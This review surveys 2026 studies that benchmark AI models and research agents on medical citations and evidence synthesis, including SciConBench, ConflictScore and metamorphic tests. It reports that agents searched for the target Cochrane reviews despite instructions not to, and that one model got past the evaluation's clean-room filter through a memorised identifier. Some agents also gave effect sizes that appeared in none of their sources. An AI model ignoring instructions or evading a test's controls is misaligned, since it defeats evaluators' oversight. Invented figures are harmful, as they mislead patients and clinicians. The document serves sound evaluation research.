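A program can check whether a source exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from ten models and research agents made by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that 5% to 18% of the links didn't work. The researchers looked up the broken links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and called a link hallucinated if the archive had no copy. By this definition, 3% to 13% of all links were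 hallucinated, though a few may have led to real pages that nobody archived.

Health care was among the worst fields in a larger test with 168,021 links. There, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links were broken, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But when these three models could use a link-checking tool and correct their answers, fewer than 1% of the final links were confirmed as broken. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20%, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already flagged.

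Checking whether a source supports a sentence is harder, because someone has to read both. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) examined 4,863 citations from agents answering unsolved biomedical questions. Of these, 0.7% didn't lead to a source. An AI judge rated 15.9% of the rest as not supporting the claim. In one case, a model wrote that a COVID-19 vaccine was about 91% effective against symptomatic illness and cited an eye study that never mentions vaccines. The figure was roughly correct and the model had named the right trial, so an answer can match the evidence and still fail a citation check.

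A judge from a different model family put the share of wrong papers at 10.6% instead of 15.9%. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) reports that automated checkers disagree too much for any single figure to be trustworthy, and recommends calibrating them against human labels. As a next step, it proposes testing whether all the evidence an answer cites, taken together, justifies its claim. That test would catch an answer that cites trial E and ignores its findings, but not one that cites only trial A, because the contrary evidence is missing from the citations. To catch the second kind of answer, a tester needs an independent account of what the studies show.

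### How SciConBench works

Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) built SciConBench from Cochrane reviews and describe it in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* A language model turns each review's stated objective into a question, and the reviewers' conclusions serve as the reference answer. By October 2026 the benchmark had 9,214 questions, and the researchers add new reviews every month.

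An agent answers each question in a paragraph. Other models then split both the answer and the reviewers' conclusions into atomic facts, statements that each contain one piece of information. For example, "The supplement may slightly improve sleep but causes nausea" would become two facts. The models rewrite each fact so that it makes sense on its own, and remove repetition and anything irrelevant in the agent's answer.

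An AI judge labels each fact in the answer as supported by the review, contradicted by it, or neither. It also checks which of the reviewers' facts appear in the answer. The scores are:

precision = share of the answer's facts that are supported × (1 − share that are contradicted)

recall = share of the reviewers' facts that the answer covers

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an answer has 20 facts. The review supports 10, contradicts 2 and doesn't address the other 8. Precision is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. If the answer covers 4 of the reviewers' 10 facts, recall is 0.4 and F1 is 0.42.

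Jung writes in *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* that agents searched for the Cochrane reviews even when instructed not to. The researchers therefore ran a clean-room test, in which software between the agent and the web removed search results from Cochrane's sites, results with "Cochrane" or the review's title in their own titles, and anything published after the review. The software also blocked pages that contained the word "Cochrane" or the review's title.

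In a check of 150 search results and pages, the filter caught 97% of the material it should have removed, including every copy of a target review. The material it missed was indirect, such as news coverage of a review. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also bypassed the filter by using a review's identifier, which it had memorised, to request the article from a medical database. The researchers then closed this loophole.

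Two medical students judged 92% of 100 generated questions faithful to the review's objective, and two doctors judged 96% of 469 atomic facts faithful to the sentence they came from. The doctors also did the same task as the AI judge, GPT-5.4 mini, on a sample of 129 facts for precision and 119 for recall. They spent about six minutes per fact, and a third doctor settled their disagreements. The judge agreed with each of the first two doctors about as often as they agreed with each other.

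### Results

The main comparison used 268 reviews, all published after the tested models' training data ended. The table gives average F1 scores for six of the eight systems.

| System | No web access | Open web | Clean room |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI o3-deep-research | not tested | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| OpenAI o4-mini-deep-research | not tested | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
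| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | not tested | 0.392 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |

Every system did worse in the clean room than on the open web. Jung and colleagues conclude that much of the open-web performance came from finding the review rather than weighing the studies. That is probably right, but the clean room's filter also removes other Cochrane reviews and newer studies, so some of the drop may come from losing legitimate evidence.

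The clean-room scores were also no better than the scores without web access, except for a tiny gain by Claude. GPT-5.1 covered slightly more of the reviewers' facts with search, but it also added more that the reviews didn't support. Training data may also have helped the models, because many Cochrane reviews update older ones, and the data could have included an earlier version with a similar conclusion.

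Newer models have done somewhat better. In September 2026 the researchers tested seven on 185 reviews published since July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 in the clean room, and the other six, including Claude Opus 5.5, scored between 0.299 and 0.324. The 0.411 isn't strictly comparable with the 0.337 from the earlier set, because the reviews differ. The two sets seem about equally hard, though, since the open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 0.308 on part of the earlier set and 0.323 on the later one. Some of the later reviews may also have appeared before the newest models' training ended.

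To see what score was possible, the researchers submitted the reviewers' own conclusions as answers to 100 of the questions, and these scored 0.95. This shows that the splitting and judging lose little information. A second team of experts who read the same studies would score lower, because they would choose different facts to mention and might disagree with the first team. Nobody has measured how much lower they would score.

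The researchers read 20 randomly chosen logs to see where agents went wrong. In 18 of them, agents failed at synthesis, or drawing a conclusion from the sources. In six logs, some of them among those 18, agents had trouble finding or choosing sources. For example, they read old studies when newer and better ones were available. Some agents claimed that a treatment worked when the evidence was "very uncertain", even after retrieving the Cochrane review containing that assessment. Others gave precise effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources.

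One contradiction the researchers describe concerns surgery for bleeding in the brain. o3-deep-research wrote that large trials, including STICH and STICH II, had found no significant improvement in survival or recovery with early open surgery. The Cochrane reviewers, who considered surgery to remove the clot more generally, concluded that it may reduce deaths and improve recovery. The agent may have reported the trials it named accurately. If so, its answer would pass both citation checks and still leave the reader with the wrong conclusion.

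### Health assistants in public use

Jung and colleagues put the same 268 questions, without the clean-room filter, to three deployed assistants: Google's AI Overviews, Google's chatbot-like AI Mode, and OpenEvidence, which is made for clinicians.

| Assistant | F1 | Facts contradicted by the review | Answers with at least one contradiction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenEvidence | 0.522 | 3.0% | 50.8% |
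| Google AI Overviews | 0.384 | 5.5% | 56.3% |
| Google AI Mode | 0.361 | 6.2% | 59.0% |

The share of answers with at least one contradiction, in the last column, is alarming, but it depends heavily on the length of the answers. OpenEvidence wrote nearly 30 facts per answer and Google's assistants about 17, so OpenEvidence had almost as many answers with a contradiction as AI Mode despite having about half as many contradictions per fact. The measure also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly marked 1% of facts as contradictions, about a quarter of answers with 30 facts would have at least one fact wrongly marked. The judge may also miss contradictions. The doctors found them in 15% of the facts they labelled, far more than the judge found for any system, although their 13 answers may not have been typical.

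Some contradictions also matter more than others, but a wrong percentage for a rare side effect counts the same as telling a patient that a useless drug works. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure whether the errors would change anyone's decision, so 50.8% shouldn't be read as the share of OpenEvidence's answers that would mislead a doctor.

The audit shows that the answers were often wrong or incomplete, but it doesn't show why. The researchers blame synthesis for these failures because the reviews were available online. However, the assistants may not have found the reviews, and outsiders can't see what they retrieved.

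### Problems with the measure

The two doctors agreed on only 69% of the labels for precision, compared with 83% for recall. These figures fall to 0.52 and 0.66 after correcting for chance agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Whether a review supports a fact is partly a matter of interpretation. In one case, both doctors accepted a claim that antibiotics don't shorten symptoms of acute rhinosinusitis (inflamed sinuses), because the review had found no benefit for colds and similar infections. The AI judge rejected it because the terms didn't match. Such noise matters less for comparing systems, unless one of them paraphrases medical terms more often than the others.

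A more serious problem is that the judge counts a true fact as unsupported if the review doesn't contain it. The judge also reads only the review's abstract and plain-language summary, so it can miss facts in the full text. In the clean room, GPT-5.1 gave about 53 facts per answer, while the reviewers' conclusions averaged about 11. The judge found 30% of GPT-5.1's facts supported, 4.5% contradicted and 66% neither. GPT-5.1 surely invented some of that 66%, but some was probably correct and useful, such as a drug's usual dose. So a low precision score doesn't mean that most of an answer is false.

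A high score doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion, because all facts count equally. Suppose an answer gives 18 supported facts about a drug's uses and side effects, one fact the review doesn't mention, and one false statement that the drug works. Its precision would be 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.86. A better test would first check whether the answer gets the main effect and its certainty right, then score the details separately.

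Reviews can also be out of date. Cochrane recommends checking for new evidence about every two years, but even a new review can miss studies published after its search. One review of a therapy for insomnia in people with cancer was published in October 2025, based on a search from April. A trial published that summer could pass the clean-room filter and improve an agent's answer, yet lower the agent's score. This should be rare among the 268 recent reviews, and a tester could avoid it by blocking anything published after a review's search date.

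The results may not extend beyond medicine. The questions are also much more precise than what most people type, because they specify the patients, the treatment and the comparison. Someone who asks "does magnesium help sleep?" leaves the assistant to work those out.

### When finding the review is the right answer

For an ordinary user, finding a current Cochrane review is a success. The review may have taken two years to produce, and an assistant that ignored it in favor of its own five-minute synthesis would serve the user poorly. The clean-room test measures what happens when no such review exists, as is usual for new treatments and for most subjects outside medicine.

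The two scores measure different things, so developers should report both. The open-web score better reflects the answers a patient or doctor would get today. The best system scored only 0.522 on that test, although an assistant could score about 0.95 by finding the right review every time and reporting its conclusions faithfully. Graders of the open-web test should also take off marks when an assistant copies an outdated review.

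The clean-room score is better for measuring progress, as long as the questions stay new. SciConBench tests each model on a fixed core set and on groups of newly published reviews. If a later model improves on the core set but not on the new reviews, it has probably memorised some of the answers.

### ConflictScore

A tester who has no review can at least check whether an answer acknowledges disagreement among its sources. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, introduce a measure for this. A language model splits the answer into claims and labels every source as supporting each claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. A claim is in conflict if at least one source supports it and at least one contradicts it. The researchers calculate two scores, and lower is better for both:

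conflict count = claims in conflict / all claims

conflict ratio = average over claims of contradicting sources / (supporting + contradicting sources)

In the researchers' example, an answer about vaccination makes six claims, each with at least one supporting source, so it would get a perfect score on an ordinary citation check. Four of the six claims also have a source that contradicts them, so the conflict count is 0.67.

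On 2,293 examples from existing datasets, a version of the labelling that used Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly identified whether the sources conflicted 93% of the time. In 28 of the 50 errors the researchers examined, the dataset's own label was wrong.

Three models then wrote short reports from sources that disagreed. About half of the claims were in conflict. Asking the models to hedge and acknowledge disagreement lowered that share only slightly, for example from 0.513 to 0.504 for GPT-5.4 mini. More detailed instructions raised it for Alibaba's Qwen3, from 0.539 to 0.558.

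Telling a model about the conflicts was more useful. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, four models each answered from ten search results, then answered again after seeing which claims conflicted. Their accuracy rose by 1.0 to 4.1 percentage points. Part of that gain came from simply asking the models to use evidence carefully, and the conflict labels added 0.8 to 2.2 points. On disputed questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. One model changed a correct answer about whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore to a wrong one because most of its sources made the same mistake.

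That error points to the measure's main weakness, which is that it counts every source equally. Suppose again that 40 old papers support a treatment and three better new ones contradict it. The claim that the treatment works has a conflict ratio of 3/43, or 0.07, while the correct claim, that it doesn't work, has a ratio of 0.93. Like vote counting, the conflict ratio would favour the wrong answer after a medical reversal. Liu and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest weighting sources by reliability.

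The scores also depend on how the model splits the answer into claims. A source that supports part of a claim counts as supporting it. As a single claim, "The supplement makes little difference on average, but one small trial found a large benefit" would have no conflict, because each of the five trials supports part of it. If the model split it into two claims, trial A would contradict one of them, and the conflict count would be 0.5. ConflictScore is a reasonable warning that an answer has hidden a disagreement, but it can't show which side the answer should have taken.

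### Changing the evidence on purpose

Another kind of test changes the evidence and checks whether the answer changes as it should. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing and use it when they have no reliable list of correct outputs. *When Knowledge Changes* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) applied it to systems that answer from a collection of documents. The study used 11 kinds of change, such as adding irrelevant text, updating a fact or removing the supporting evidence, and ran more than 28,000 altered versions. The systems responded wrongly in 4.9% to 10.2% of cases. Checked against known correct answers, the method detected faults much more reliably than standard automated scores (an F1 of at least 0.93, against 0.57 for the best standard score).

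Their tests mostly concerned looking up facts, but the same method can be used for conflicting studies. The tester writes reports of the five sleep trials, gives the supplement an invented name so that the assistant can't answer from memory, and asks for a pooled estimate and a conclusion in GRADE's wording. The correct response to each change then follows from the calculations in earlier sections.

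| Change | Random-effects estimate | Correct conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.09 (−0.06 to 0.25) | May make little or no difference |
| Reverse the order of the trials | The same | The same |
| Make trial A ten times as large | 0.24 (−0.08 to 0.56) | The evidence is very uncertain |
| Add a news story about trial A | The same | The same |
| Mark trial A as retracted | 0.04 (−0.06 to 0.15) | Probably makes little or no difference |

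**Reversing the order.** The tester can reverse the order of the documents and check whether the answer changes. Answers can vary even when the order stays the same, so the tester should also repeat the original order several times and count only the changes beyond this normal variation. In the earlier experiments on document order, small models often failed this test on health questions. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) likewise found that models were less likely to revise a prior belief when the evidence confirming it came first.

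The tester changes trial A from 33 people to 330 and keeps its effect at 0.80. The confidence interval must narrow to match (0.58 to 1.02), or the trial report will be inconsistent. A model that ignores sample size will give the same answer as before, while one that follows only the most impressive trial will switch to "yes". The right response is less obvious because the pooled estimate rises above 0.2, the smallest important effect, but two large trials now have clearly conflicting results and I² rises to 90%. Reviewers would lower the certainty rating by one level for inconsistency, as well as the two levels for blinding and imprecision, leaving it very low.

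If adding a duplicate of trial A raises the estimate to 0.16, the assistant has counted the trial twice. Models seem prone to this error. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) cites a finding that repeating one source word for word swayed models as strongly as real agreement between several sources. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), extra training and a prompt about credibility cut one measure of this bias from 33.2 to 7.2. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) reports that dividing the same content into different records can also change how much weight some models give it. This matters for search assistants because retrievers split papers into passages.

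A harder version adds a second paper with a different title and authors but the same participants. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns against counting such papers as independent evidence. The tester should also try a new trial that finds the same result as trial A in different people, which should raise the estimate to 0.16. An assistant that passes the duplicate test only because it ignores everything resembling a study it has already read would fail this test.

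If the tester marks trial A as retracted, the assistant should drop it, tell the reader why, and become more confident, since the remaining interval no longer includes an important benefit. The tester can put the notice on the paper itself or, for a harder and more realistic test, only in a retraction database. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) estimates that one public collection of training text contains about a third of the retracted papers checked. For 79% of those, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction.

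A sound trial with a minor published correction is a useful control because the assistant should keep it as evidence. False alarms may be rare. Thelwall also asked about 34,070 articles that journals had not retracted, and the models labeled at most 55 as retracted.

Testers can edit the documents before the system indexes them, which tests both the search and the model, or edit the passages that reach the model, which tests only how it weighs the evidence. Kim and colleagues found that the two methods exposed largely different faults, so developers should use both. Outsiders can't edit a commercial assistant's index, but they can paste or upload the five reports.

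Passing some of these tests proves little by itself. An assistant that always answers "the evidence is mixed" would pass the reversal and duplicate tests. It would fail the retraction test, where the answer should become firmer, so tests that require the answer to change should count at least as much as tests that require it to stay the same. An assistant could also react correctly to every change and still start from the wrong conclusion, for example because its search never finds trial E. Only comparing its answer with an independent review or a later large trial would reveal that error.
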